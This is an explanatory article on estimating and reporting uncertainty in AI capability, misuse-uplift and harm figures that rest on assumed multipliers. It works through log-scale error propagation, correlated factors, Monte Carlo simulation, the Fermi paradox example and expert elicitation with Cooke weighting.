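# Communicating uncertain estimates of AI capability and harm that rest on assumed multipliers

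## What these estimates are and where the assumed multipliers enter

Many published figures about artificial intelligence are estimates of quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the number of people a chatbot harms or how much AI speeds up the building of the next model. Analysts start from something they counted, such as the share of sampled conversations that a filter flagged, and multiply it by further factors, called multipliers, to estimate the quantity they want. Some multipliers are measured, but others are assumed, meaning that someone set them by judgement, by analogy with another case or by convention because nobody had measured them for the case at hand. If an assumed multiplier could plausibly be three times larger or three times smaller than its stated value, the highest plausible result is nine times the lowest, even before accounting for any other uncertainty.

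### A small invented chain

Suppose a company wants to know how many users of its chatbot show signs of a mental-health crisis in a given week. It has 10 million weekly users. Staff draw 20,000 conversations at random and run them through a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which flags 40 of them, or 0.2%. The staff believe that the classifier misses about half of the real cases, so they double the result:

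0.002 × 10,000,000 × 2 = 40,000 people

| Factor | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share of conversations | 0.2% | Counted, in a random sample |
| Weekly users | 10 million | Counted, from login records |
| Correction for missed cases | 2 | Assumed |
| Conversion from conversations to people | 1 | Assumed, and absent from the formula |

The correction for missed cases adds the most uncertainty to the estimate. If the classifier catches four cases in five, the right multiplier is 1.25 and the answer is 25,000 people. If it catches one in ten, the multiplier is 10 and the answer is 200,000. The staff can't tell from the sample which multiplier is right. This factor often remains a guess because measuring it requires reading conversations that the classifier didn't flag, where crises are also rare. Even if 2 is correct, a person who reads a thousand unflagged conversations should expect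 to find about two missed cases, and has roughly one chance in seven of finding none.

The last row of the table is easier to overlook. The formula applies a share of conversations to a number of users, which works only if the share of users with a flagged conversation is the same as the share of conversations flagged. If each user has twenty conversations a week, the company handles 200 million conversations, and 0.2% of them is 400,000. Those could come from 400,000 people with one flagged conversation each, or from 20,000 people with twenty each. The chain above assumes the lower number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) avoids this problem by giving separate shares for users and for messages.

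False alarms have the opposite effect. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In the invented chain, if the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 20 of the 40 flags would be mistakes.

### Measured and assumed factors

*Classification of Components of Uncertainty*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts the components of a result's uncertainty by the method used to evaluate them. Type A evaluations use statistical analysis of repeated observations, and Type B evaluations use anything else. JCGM's *Type B evaluation of measurement uncertainty*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, gives examples ranging from a calibration certificate to limits deduced from personal experience. An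 assumed multiplier most resembles the limits deduced from personal experience.

Judgement is a legitimate source for a multiplier, but NIST asks that a Type B component include a spread, which the analyst takes from an assumed probability distribution based on all the available information. By that standard, "the classifier misses about half" is incomplete because it gives no spread. A usable version would be "it catches between a tenth and four fifths, most likely half".

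The distinction between measured and assumed is also different from the one between random and systematic error. Suppose psychiatrists label 200 conversations as genuine crises and the company counts how many of them the classifier catches. The correction is now measured, with some random error that depends on which 200 conversations the psychiatrists saw. If the company then uses the same hit rate in every weekly figure for a year, that error shifts all 52 figures in the same direction, and averaging them does not remove it. A second company that uses this hit rate for its own chatbot is making an assumption, because its users write differently and nobody has tested the classifier on them.

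### Four kinds of figure

**Task length.** A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is estimated to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, publishes the best-known series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure depends on how many human hours the evaluator assigns to each task, since those hours convert passes and failures into a duration.

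The **speed-up of AI research** is the pace of progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates this ratio for the developer Anthropic. The speed-up usually depends on progress per unit of productivity, or how much sooner a better model arrives when each researcher gets a given amount more done. Productivity gains can differ a great deal from the speed-up, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's warning that individual gains do not amount to an acceleration of the whole company. An analyst also can't infer a speed-up directly from a time horizon. For that conversion, METR wants records of how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand.

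**Misuse uplift.** Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than without it, usually given as a ratio to the baseline, which is their performance without AI. For misuse, the people are attackers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, write the risk as a product of four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. AI can raise any of them, and a 50% rise in all four multiplies the risk by about five. The estimate usually depends on converting a model's test score into an attacker's chance of success. Direct evidence for that conversion is lacking, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate it.

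**Harm rates.** A harm rate is the share of users, conversations or outputs in which a defined harm occurs. To estimate how many people are affected, an analyst multiplies it by the number of users each sampled user represents and by a correction for the classifier's mistakes, as in the invented chain.

### Sampling error, measurement error and doubt about the model

Sampling error is the chance difference between a sample and the population it was drawn from. For a share *p* observed in *N* independent cases, its usual size is the standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). In the invented chain, it is about 0.03 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 0.14% to 0.26%.

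If the staff drew many samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true share. A 95% credible interval is a single interval that has a 95% chance of containing the true share, and readers commonly misread confidence intervals this way. To compute a credible interval, an analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of what seemed plausible beforehand, and updates it with the data. The prior is another assumption, though it hardly matters when there is plenty of data.

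The textbook formula is unreliable when there is little data. If a classifier flags none of 20 conversations, the standard error is zero and the interval is a single point at 0%, as though the company had proved that no user was in crisis. A credible interval that starts from a flat prior runs from about 0.1% to 16%, which better reflects the uncertainty left after only 20 conversations. The error is smaller with more data, but it can persist. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated test results for which they knew the true answer, and found that with 100 questions the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend credible intervals or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the formula.

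Measurement error arises when an instrument, such as a classifier, a stopwatch or an AI model that grades other models' answers, misreads a case. A larger sample does not remove this error. For AI graders, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives a confidence interval that combines uncertainty from the graded answers with uncertainty from a calibration set, a smaller collection on which the analyst has checked the grader against known labels. As the number of graded answers grows, the first source of uncertainty shrinks toward zero, but the second remains. A company could therefore run its classifier over every conversation it hosts and still know the harm rate no more precisely than the calibration set allows.

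Doubt about the model is doubt about the analyst's formula, not the AI. One example is the missing conversion from conversations to people, and another is the choice of what a test result stands for. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for which questions happened to be in the test. Two AI systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even the wider interval covers only similar questions, and an employer or an attacker may ask quite different ones.

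### Statistical interval and total range

A confidence or credible interval is a statistical interval when it covers only the uncertainty that its model represents, such as sampling error. A total range also covers uncertainty about the assumed multipliers and the choice of model.

In the invented chain, the statistical interval for the number of people in crisis is 28,000 to 52,000, with the correction for missed cases fixed at exactly 2. The top is 1.9 times the bottom, and it would still be if the staff had fixed the correction at 1.25 or 10, because multiplying both ends by a constant doesn't account for uncertainty about that constant. If the correction can vary from 1.25 to 10, the range becomes roughly 17,000 to 260,000, a factor of fifteen. If the conversion from conversations to people can also vary from 1 to 20, the top passes five million, over half of all users. This suggests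 that combining all the extremes is a poor way to build a range, but the original interval is still too narrow because it treats the assumed multipliers as exact.

Election polls are a rare case where we can measure how much error a statistical interval leaves out, because the votes are later counted. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level American contests with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what the reported margins implied. The 95% intervals contained the outcome for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of presidential polls.

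Some of the excess came from errors that polls of the same race shared, which averaged about 2 points. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and make similar guesses about who will vote. A turnout guess affects a poll much as an assumed multiplier affects an AI estimate, and agreement between polls that share the guess is only weak evidence that they are right. The factor of two applies to these polls and not to surveys in general, since a small, careful random sample can do better and a huge sample of volunteers can do far worse.

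How much wider the total range is than the statistical interval depends on which source of uncertainty is largest. When a test has few tasks, sampling error may already be much larger than the other sources. For example, METR (2026) found that reasonable alternative calculations of its time horizons mostly stayed inside the published intervals, although those intervals leave out the noise in the human working times. When a harm rate comes from a large sample, the statistical interval is tiny and nearly all of the uncertainty is in the multipliers.

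### Who produces the figures and who acts on them

Many of the figures come from developers, because they hold the usage logs and the unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies have been the main source of details about the technology and its risks. Independent evaluators such as METR depend on those companies for access. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but the companies give it free use of their models, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report on its research.

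Government institutes such as NIST work on both evaluation methods and tests of particular systems. Campaign groups usually have to rely on what a product makes public. The New York Times (2026) reported, for instance, that the Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of images made by the chatbot Grok, counted the sexualized ones and scaled that count up to the total number of images. A developer may have reason to prefer a small multiplier, and a campaign group a large one. Even without such motives, two analysts can choose multipliers that differ by a factor of ten when no data settle the value.

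Developers are also among the first to act on the results. Several have set thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which they commit to take action. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic's threshold for research speed-up is two years of progress in one, and that the company plans to have stronger protection against theft of its AI and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. Outsiders sometimes check how a developer's results compare with its threshold, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

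Public bodies use the figures too. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, and Murray and colleagues point out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI stresses risk modelling. The New York Times article on Grok went into the record of the US House of Representatives, where the scaled-up total appears next to the sample size. Neither the excerpted count nor the total has a range.

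## Listing the assumptions and carrying uncertainty through the multiplication

An analyst who has to publish a figure built on assumed multipliers can first define the quantity, then write the formula, list every factor with its source and range, combine the ranges, and finally test which assumptions affect the result. Older fields with the same problem use a similar method. Compilers of national greenhouse-gas inventories multiply things they can count, such as cows, by things they know less well, such as the methane from each cow's manure. *Uncertainties* (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), a chapter in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's guidelines for these compilers, says that an uncertainty assessment works best while the data are still being collected.

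### Defining the quantity and writing the formula

A quantity is well defined if two people with perfect data would report the same number. "How many users are in crisis" fails that test, while "how many people, in the first week of June, sent the chatbot at least one message that a psychiatrist would label as a sign of crisis" nearly passes, although psychiatrists can disagree about the label. The longer wording also makes it clearer that the figure doesn't measure how many people the chatbot put in crisis. Estimating that would require a baseline and at least one more factor.

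The units of the formula should cancel, which they did not in the invented chatbot chain. In full, the formula is:

people in crisis = conversations × share flagged × share of flags that are right ÷ share of real cases caught ÷ crisis conversations per person in crisis

A factor belongs in the formula even if the analyst believes it equals 1, because once it is written down, someone has to give it a range. For example, an estimate of how much AI speeds up research needs an explicit term for how much progress each unit of productivity brings.

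Deciding how finely to split a formula takes judgement. Murray and colleagues find that smaller pieces are easier for experts to estimate and to match with test results. But an expert who estimates a whole step considers every route to success, including routes that no list of sub-steps would contain. Experts who estimate narrow pieces may also picture different mechanisms, so that their combined estimates don't fit any coherent scenario. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when the choice of pieces would add more error than it removes, typically where there are data on a step's outcome but not on how it comes about.

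### The assumption table

The next step is to make a table with one row per factor. The European Food Safety Authority similarly requires its assessors to describe in words which uncertainties they identified and how these affect the outcome. The table for the chatbot might look like this, with invented values.

| Factor | Middle value | 90% range | Factor either way | Source | Likely error in the result |
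|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the week | 200 million | Negligible | 1.0 | Measured, from server logs | None known |
| Share flagged | 0.2% | 0.15% to 0.26% | 1.3 | Measured, 40 of 20,000 | Either direction |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 1.5 | Borrowed from tests on another chatbot | Too high, if crises are rarer here |
| Share of real cases caught | 0.28 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 2.8 | Elicited from psychiatrists | Too low, if they mostly saw cases that the classifier caught |
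| Crisis conversations per person in crisis | 4.5 | 1 to 20 | 4.5 | Assumed by staff | Too high, if people in crisis come back more often |

Elicited and borrowed values are still assumed multipliers, but a reader can trace them to a group of experts or an earlier test. The fourth column gives the range as a ratio. "A factor of 1.5 either way" means the range runs from the middle value divided by 1.5 to the middle value times 1.5.

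Widening a range does not correct bias. Paciornik and colleagues tell compilers to look for causes of bias first and correct them where they can. If the psychiatrists probably overrated the classifier, it is better to lower the middle value than to widen the range. The last column is for biases whose direction the analyst can guess but whose size is unknown.

The staff originally guessed that the hit rate was "between a tenth and four fifths, most likely half". Half is five times the bottom of that range, but the top is only 1.6 times half, so half is not the middle in ratio terms. The table keeps both ends and uses 0.28 as the central value because it is equally far from each in ratio terms. According to the *Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017) from IPCS, an international chemical-safety programme, toxicologists do the same with lopsided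 factors because they mainly want the range. This choice raises the central estimate for the chatbot by about 77%, so the table should record it.

### Why products belong on a log scale

Analysts often write uncertainty as a plus-or-minus percentage. When estimates are multiplied, Paciornik and colleagues combine their percentages by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum. In their example of manure from dairy cows, uncertainties of 3%, 20%, 4%, 20% and 30% combine to 41.5%. They describe this rule as reasonably accurate when the percentages are below about 30%.

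Combining percentage uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares doesn't work for most assumed multipliers. A factor of 3 either way runs from 67% below the middle value to 200% above it. The guidelines' rough fix for such lopsided ranges is to enter the larger percentage. Three such factors then combine to plus or minus 346%, which makes the lower end of the estimate a negative number of people.

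Logarithms avoid this because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln(*A* × *B* × *C*) = ln *A* + ln *B* + ln *C*

On the log scale, a factor of 3 either way is a symmetrical ±1.10, since ln 3 = 1.10 and ln(1/3) = −1.10. Division becomes subtraction and is no harder to handle. When the factors are independent, the variances of their logs add, as they do for any sum of independent quantities. If each log also has a normal distribution, then so does the sum, and the product has a lognormal distribution. The 90% range of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side. That constant is the same for each factor and for the product, so it cancels, leaving a rule for the ranges themselves. If the factors are uncertain by *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃ either way, the product is uncertain by *K* either way, where

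ln *K* = √((ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² + (ln *k*₃)²)

If three independent factors each have a 90% range of a factor of 3 either way, then ln *K* = √3 × ln 3 ≈ 1.90, and *K* is about 6.7. The product's 90% range runs from the middle value divided by 6.7 to the middle value times 6.7, so the top is about 45 times the bottom.

Multiplying the endpoints gives a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 either way, so the top of the range is 729 times the bottom. That range is too wide because multiplying the endpoints treats all three factors as erring in the same direction at once. Each factor has a 5% chance of exceeding its upper end, and the chance that all three do is one in 8,000. The product can also pass 27 in other ways, for example if one factor is extremely high and the others moderately so, but the total chance is still only about 0.2%. Multiplying three 95th percentiles therefore gives roughly the 99.8th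 percentile of the product. This effect grows with the number of factors. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) discusses it in risk assessment, where cautious analysts long multiplied one upper bound by another.

IPCS works through a real example from toxicology. Toxicologists estimate a safe human dose by taking a dose that affects animals and dividing it by factors for body size, other differences between species, and differences among people. Multiplying the bounds of these factors gives a range from 0.14 to 328, a more than 2,000-fold spread. Combining the same factors as lognormal distributions gives 0.81 to 59, or about 73-fold. *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) provides formulas for doing these calculations on a desk calculator.

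For the chatbot, the middle values multiply to about 190,000 people, and the rule gives an uncertainty of a factor of 6.6 in either direction. The 90% range is therefore roughly 29,000 to 1.25 million. That is still very wide, but it is narrower than the range of 7,700 to 4.7 million that multiplying the endpoints would have given.

### Mean and median

A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls the mean above the median. If *s* is the standard deviation of the log, the mean is the median times e^(*s*²/2), and the most likely value is the median times e^(−*s*²). Both are standard formulas that ecoinvent, a database for environmental life-cycle studies, provides to its users. For the three-factor product, *s* is 1.90 ÷ 1.645 = 1.16, so the mean is about 1.95 times the median and the most likely value is about a quarter of the median.

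Any of the three numbers could be called "the best estimate". In the chatbot case the median is 190,000 people and the mean is about 370,000, and if a report gives one without saying which it is, readers may assume it is the other. The median suits a reader who wants a figure that is as likely to be too high as too low. The mean suits a reader who must add up expected costs or harms over many cases because, unlike medians, means can be added. But the true value of the three-factor product has a 72% chance of being below its mean, so the mean is a poor description of what is likely.

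The gap between the mean and the median grows quickly with the uncertainty. If three independent factors are each uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of 54 in either direction, and its mean is 19 times its median. Most of that mean comes from unlikely, very high values, and nobody has checked how those values are distributed.

An analyst also has to use the same statistic for every factor. Multiplying the medians of lognormal factors gives the median of the product, and multiplying the means of independent factors gives the mean of the product. Experts who give the most likely value of each factor may mean the peak of its distribution, and in the three-factor example the median of the product is 3.8 times the product of the peaks.

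### When factors move together

The factor of 6.7 depends on the multipliers being independent. By IPCS's definition, multipliers are independent if learning the true value of one would not change the uncertainty about the others. Many multipliers in AI estimates fail this test. An analyst who expects a lot from AI may set several of them high for that reason, and a single fact, such as how skilled attackers are, can raise several together.

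With correlation, the variance of the log gains an extra term for each pair of factors:

variance of the log = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + 2(*r*₁₂*s*₁*s*₂ + *r*₁₃*s*₁*s*₃ + *r*₂₃*s*₂*s*₃)

Here *r* is the correlation between the logs of two factors, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The table below gives the result for three factors, each uncertain by a multiple of 3 in either direction, when every pair has the same correlation.

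| Correlation | Product's uncertainty either way | Top of range ÷ bottom | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 | 45 | 1.95 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 106 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 217 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 27 | 729 | 7.4 |

Multiplying the endpoints gives the right range when the factors are perfectly correlated, and even a modest correlation widens the range noticeably. Correlation can also narrow it. In the dairy example, farmers divide manure among three storage systems. The shares must sum to one, so overestimating one share means underestimating at least one other. Paciornik and colleagues simulated the total both ways and found an uncertainty of 37.2% when they ignored this link and 36.4% when they included it.

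They advise merging factors that are almost fully correlated and estimating the combination directly. Partial correlation is harder to handle because there is seldom any data on it. Murray and colleagues leave out the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, though they expect more people to try when attacks succeed more often. But each run of their simulation takes every factor from a single expert, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates are multiplied together rather than mixed with other experts' estimates. An analyst with no basis for choosing a correlation can at least compute the range at correlations of 0 and 0.5 and report both.

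### Finding the factors that matter

When the factors are independent, the variances of their logs add, so each factor contributes a share of the total variance. That share is the factor's (ln *k*)² divided by the sum of (ln *k*)² over all the factors. In the chatbot table, the number of crisis conversations per person accounts for 63% of the variance, the fraction of cases caught for 30%, the fraction of flags that are correct for 5% and the sample for 2%.

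These shares show where more data would help. If the company ran its classifier on ten times as many conversations, the uncertainty would fall from 6.6 to 6.5 either way. If it learned the exact number of crisis conversations per person, the uncertainty would fall to about 3.2. It could probably get most of that reduction by searching its logs for how often the same account appears among the flagged conversations, which is much easier than it sounds. IPCS uses the shares this way to decide which studies to run next, and Rai and Krewski (1998) extend the method to separate uncertainty about a factor from real differences between people.

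If a factor's range is too narrow, its share will be too small, and people are likely to overlook it. A sensitivity analysis should therefore also change the doubtful ranges and recompute the result. For example, if the classifier might catch as few as one case in fifty, instead of one in ten, the median rises from 190,000 to about 420,000 and the upper end from 1.25 million to 4.8 million. IPCS prefers such recalculations to a verbal warning because readers interpret words differently. It also considers even a rough range better than none, because leaving out an uncertainty amounts to assuming that it is zero.

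### Monte Carlo simulation

The log rule is exact only for lognormal factors in a pure product. Monte Carlo simulation works for any distribution and any formula. The computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 90% range, and the average of all the results is the mean. If factors are correlated, the computer draws their values from a joint distribution.

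Analysts often simulate when some inputs are shares or probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, and the one in the chatbot table implies a 2% chance that more than 100% of flags are right. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. Simulation also suits formulas that add as well as multiply, such as a total over several kinds of attack.

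The choice of distribution often matters less than people expect. If the three factors have flat distributions on the log scale, with the same 90% ranges as before, the product is uncertain by a factor of 7.6 either way instead of 6.7. IPCS compared its lognormal shortcut with full simulations in 16 typical cases, and the ends of the ranges differed by no more than 30%. A flat distribution on the *ordinary* scale has a larger effect. Between one third and 3, it puts three quarters of the probability above 1, and the three-factor product has a mean of 4.6. Someone who chose it as a neutral option would unintentionally more than double the mean.

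Paciornik and colleagues recommend checking any simulation against the simple calculation. If the two results differ greatly, either the distributions are strongly skewed or the code has a mistake.

### Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, in a galaxy with so many stars, there was no sign of other civilizations. People usually make the puzzle precise with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years that a detectable civilization lasts. Astronomers know the early factors fairly well. Nobody has measured how often life begins, but most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for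 that too.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single guess for each uncertain factor. Its toy example multiplies nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of a civilization at any given star. Setting every factor to its midpoint of 0.1 makes that chance one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When the nine factors were instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

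The point estimate of 100 civilizations equals the mean over all the draws, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But the median is only about 9, and in roughly a quarter of the draws the expected number is below 1, because a few low factors are enough to make the whole product tiny. It is therefore a mistake to treat 100 as a known quantity when calculating how likely an empty galaxy is.

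In the full version, which uses ranges based on the scientific literature, the mean is 27 million civilizations in the galaxy and the median is 0.32. There is a 52% probability that the expected number is below 1. Readers would conclude that the galaxy is crowded if they saw only the mean, but that we are probably alone if they saw only the median.

Nearly all of this comes from one factor, the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give it a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, based on arguments about chemistry. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the probability of an expected number below 1 was still 41%. The conclusion is therefore robust to errors in the other six factors but very dependent on this one. The distribution of the result also has two humps, which no lognormal could reproduce,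 so the shortcut formula would have failed here.

Later work on the origin of life shows how much depends on that kind of choice. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) find that an analyst's prior probability that life emerges influences the answer more than the fact that life arose on Earth. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) shows that results from a commonly used prior depend strongly on the arbitrary limits its users set. With a different prior, life's early start on Earth favours a fast origin over a slow one by at least three to one. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) recounts how Brewer, in 2008, traced an earlier conclusion that life starts easily to an accidentally informative prior. When Brewer spread the probability evenly over many orders of magnitude, low rates remained plausible.

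The case against point estimates still holds, because it requires only a wide range that reaches low values. The 52% figure is less secure, because it depends on the assumed width of one distribution. Few multipliers in AI estimates are uncertain by close to 50 orders of magnitude, so the gap between mean and median is correspondingly smaller. But whenever one assumed factor has a much wider range than the rest, the final probability largely reflects that assumption.

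### A missing factor or a wrong formula

Every range so far assumes the formula is correct. In the full chatbot table, the number of crisis conversations per person, which the original formula left out, contributes 63% of the log variance. No simulation of the original formula would have revealed this, however many draws it used, because a simulation can vary only the quantities in the formula.

Omissions often bias an estimate in one direction. Fault models of attacks usually include a "leak" term for routes to success that the analyst didn't think of. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, which can only lower the estimated risk. Leaving out an obstacle would raise it. Paciornik and colleagues likewise note that an emissions inventory can be precise and still wrong if its compiler overlooked a source.

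*Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that any risk assessment gives the probability of a hazard only on condition that its main argument is correct. The full probability has two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm if the argument is right) × P(right) + P(harm if it is wrong) × P(wrong)

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but the calculation has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the calculated risk. For very small probabilities, the reliability of the argument can matter more than its result. An estimate of 190,000 people is less sensitive to this problem, but a wrong formula can still change it by more than the stated range.

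Some checks test the formula itself. A second analyst can estimate the same quantity another way, such as by surveying a random sample of users instead of scanning conversations, and a large disagreement would point to a mistake in one of the formulas. Analysts can also compare a model's predictions with what happens. Murray and colleagues say that if the model forecast a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly totals didn't change, the analysts should review its factors as well as their values. When nobody can judge how far off the ranges might be, IPCS recommends telling decision-makers that the stated uncertainty is itself uncertain by an unknown amount.

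## Setting ranges for factors nobody has measured

The widest ranges in the chatbot table came from psychiatrists, who estimated the share of real crises that the classifier catches, and staff, who guessed how often a person in crisis writes. A 90% range is well calibrated if ranges like it contain the true value about 90% of the time. People's ranges are often too narrow to meet that standard, so analysts use structured procedures, called expert elicitation, to get better ones.

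### Running an elicitation

Few people know enough to estimate an AI multiplier, because doing so usually requires knowledge of two fields. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that a workshop of 22 specialists wanted experts who understand both the domain, such as cyberattacks, and how AI is developing. Generalist forecasters with good records might fill some gaps, but participants questioned whether their skill carries over to such technical questions. Experts are also hard to recruit. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study of how much AI helps cyberattackers, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Those who accept may hold different views from those who decline, so a report should state how many experts were approached and how many took part.

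Every expert should get the same briefing, with the factor's exact definition, the baseline and any existing data. The facilitator then asks for quantiles before a best guess, because people who begin with a best guess tend to anchor on it and move too little in either direction. A quantile is a value that the truth has a stated chance of falling below, so the 5% and 95% quantiles are the ends of a 90% range. The first question might be "What number is so low that you see only a 5% chance of the truth being lower?" The facilitator then asks the matching question for the top of the range, and asks for the middle last.

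Whoever asks experts for a middle value should also specify whether they mean the median or the most likely value. Murray and colleagues note that experts tend to report the most likely value, not the median. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitators explained that they would treat each expert's three numbers as the two ends of a 90% range and a median, and that the median didn't have to be halfway between the ends.

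Some protocols let experts choose their own confidence level, which reduces overconfidence. Under IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which Murray and colleagues followed, an expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the chance that the true value lies in that range. The analyst then converts the ranges to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert gives a multiplier of 2 to 8 with 70% confidence. If the distribution is lognormal, a 90% range is 1.59 times as wide on the log scale as a 70% range, so the converted range is about 1.3 to 12, a factor of 3 either side of 4.

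In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer alone and write down their reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the numbers and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that three rounds typically take three to four months. Murray and colleagues ran two rounds with an online discussion in between. A single attack scenario, with ten factors and five levels of AI capability, required up to 50 estimates per expert per round.

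The discussion can also catch mistakes. One of the nine experts gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. But a narrower spread after discussion is weak evidence of accuracy, because experts can converge on the same wrong answer, so the first-round answers are worth keeping.

### Combining the answers

Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. If one expert gives 1 to 3 and another gives 10 to 30, the averaged range is 5.5 to 16.5, which leaves out all of the first expert's range and the upper part of the second's. If the analyst instead draws half of the simulated values from each expert's distribution, the 90% range is about 1.1 to 27, which is very wide but reflects what the two experts believe.

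The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to weight them equally. The main alternative, Cooke's classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, which are test questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of a calibration score and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

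The calibration score compares where the true answers fell with where they should have fallen. For a perfectly calibrated expert, 5% of them fall below the range, 45% in its lower half, 45% in its upper half and 5% above it. If *p* is the expected share in each of these four bins, *s* the observed share and *q* the number of questions, the discrepancy is

*D* = 2*q* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The score is the probability, from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. On ten questions, an expert with one true answer below the range, one above it and four in each half scores 0.83, while an expert with three below, three above and two in each half scores 0.002. Even if the second expert's ranges were three times as informative, the first would get about 150 times the weight.

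It is unclear how much this weighting helps. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison over 45 cases, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 and beat both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. But the comparison used the same formula and test questions that had set the weights, which favours Cooke's method. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

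Performance weights also need test questions that resemble the real question. The food-price study drew its questions from past price changes. For AI, an analyst could use unpublished trial results or benchmark scores that the experts haven't seen. Ten questions whose answers all depend on the same event provide less information than ten unrelated ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this. Equal weights are the safer default when the panel is small and there are few good test questions.

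### Correcting ranges that are too narrow

Ranges that miss too often can need a large correction. If a panel's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, they are really 50% ranges. For a lognormal distribution, a true 90% range is 2.44 times as wide on the log scale, so a stated factor of 3 either way becomes a factor of about 15. Few analysts would publish a correction that large on general evidence alone, but a panel's own results on test questions could justify it.

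An expert's ranges should also be wider when their best guess is far from everyone else's, at least if all the experts have the same information. Murray and colleagues measured this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group's average, though a high correlation wouldn't show that the group was right. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts barely adjusted their ranges.

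### What developers believed about their own speed

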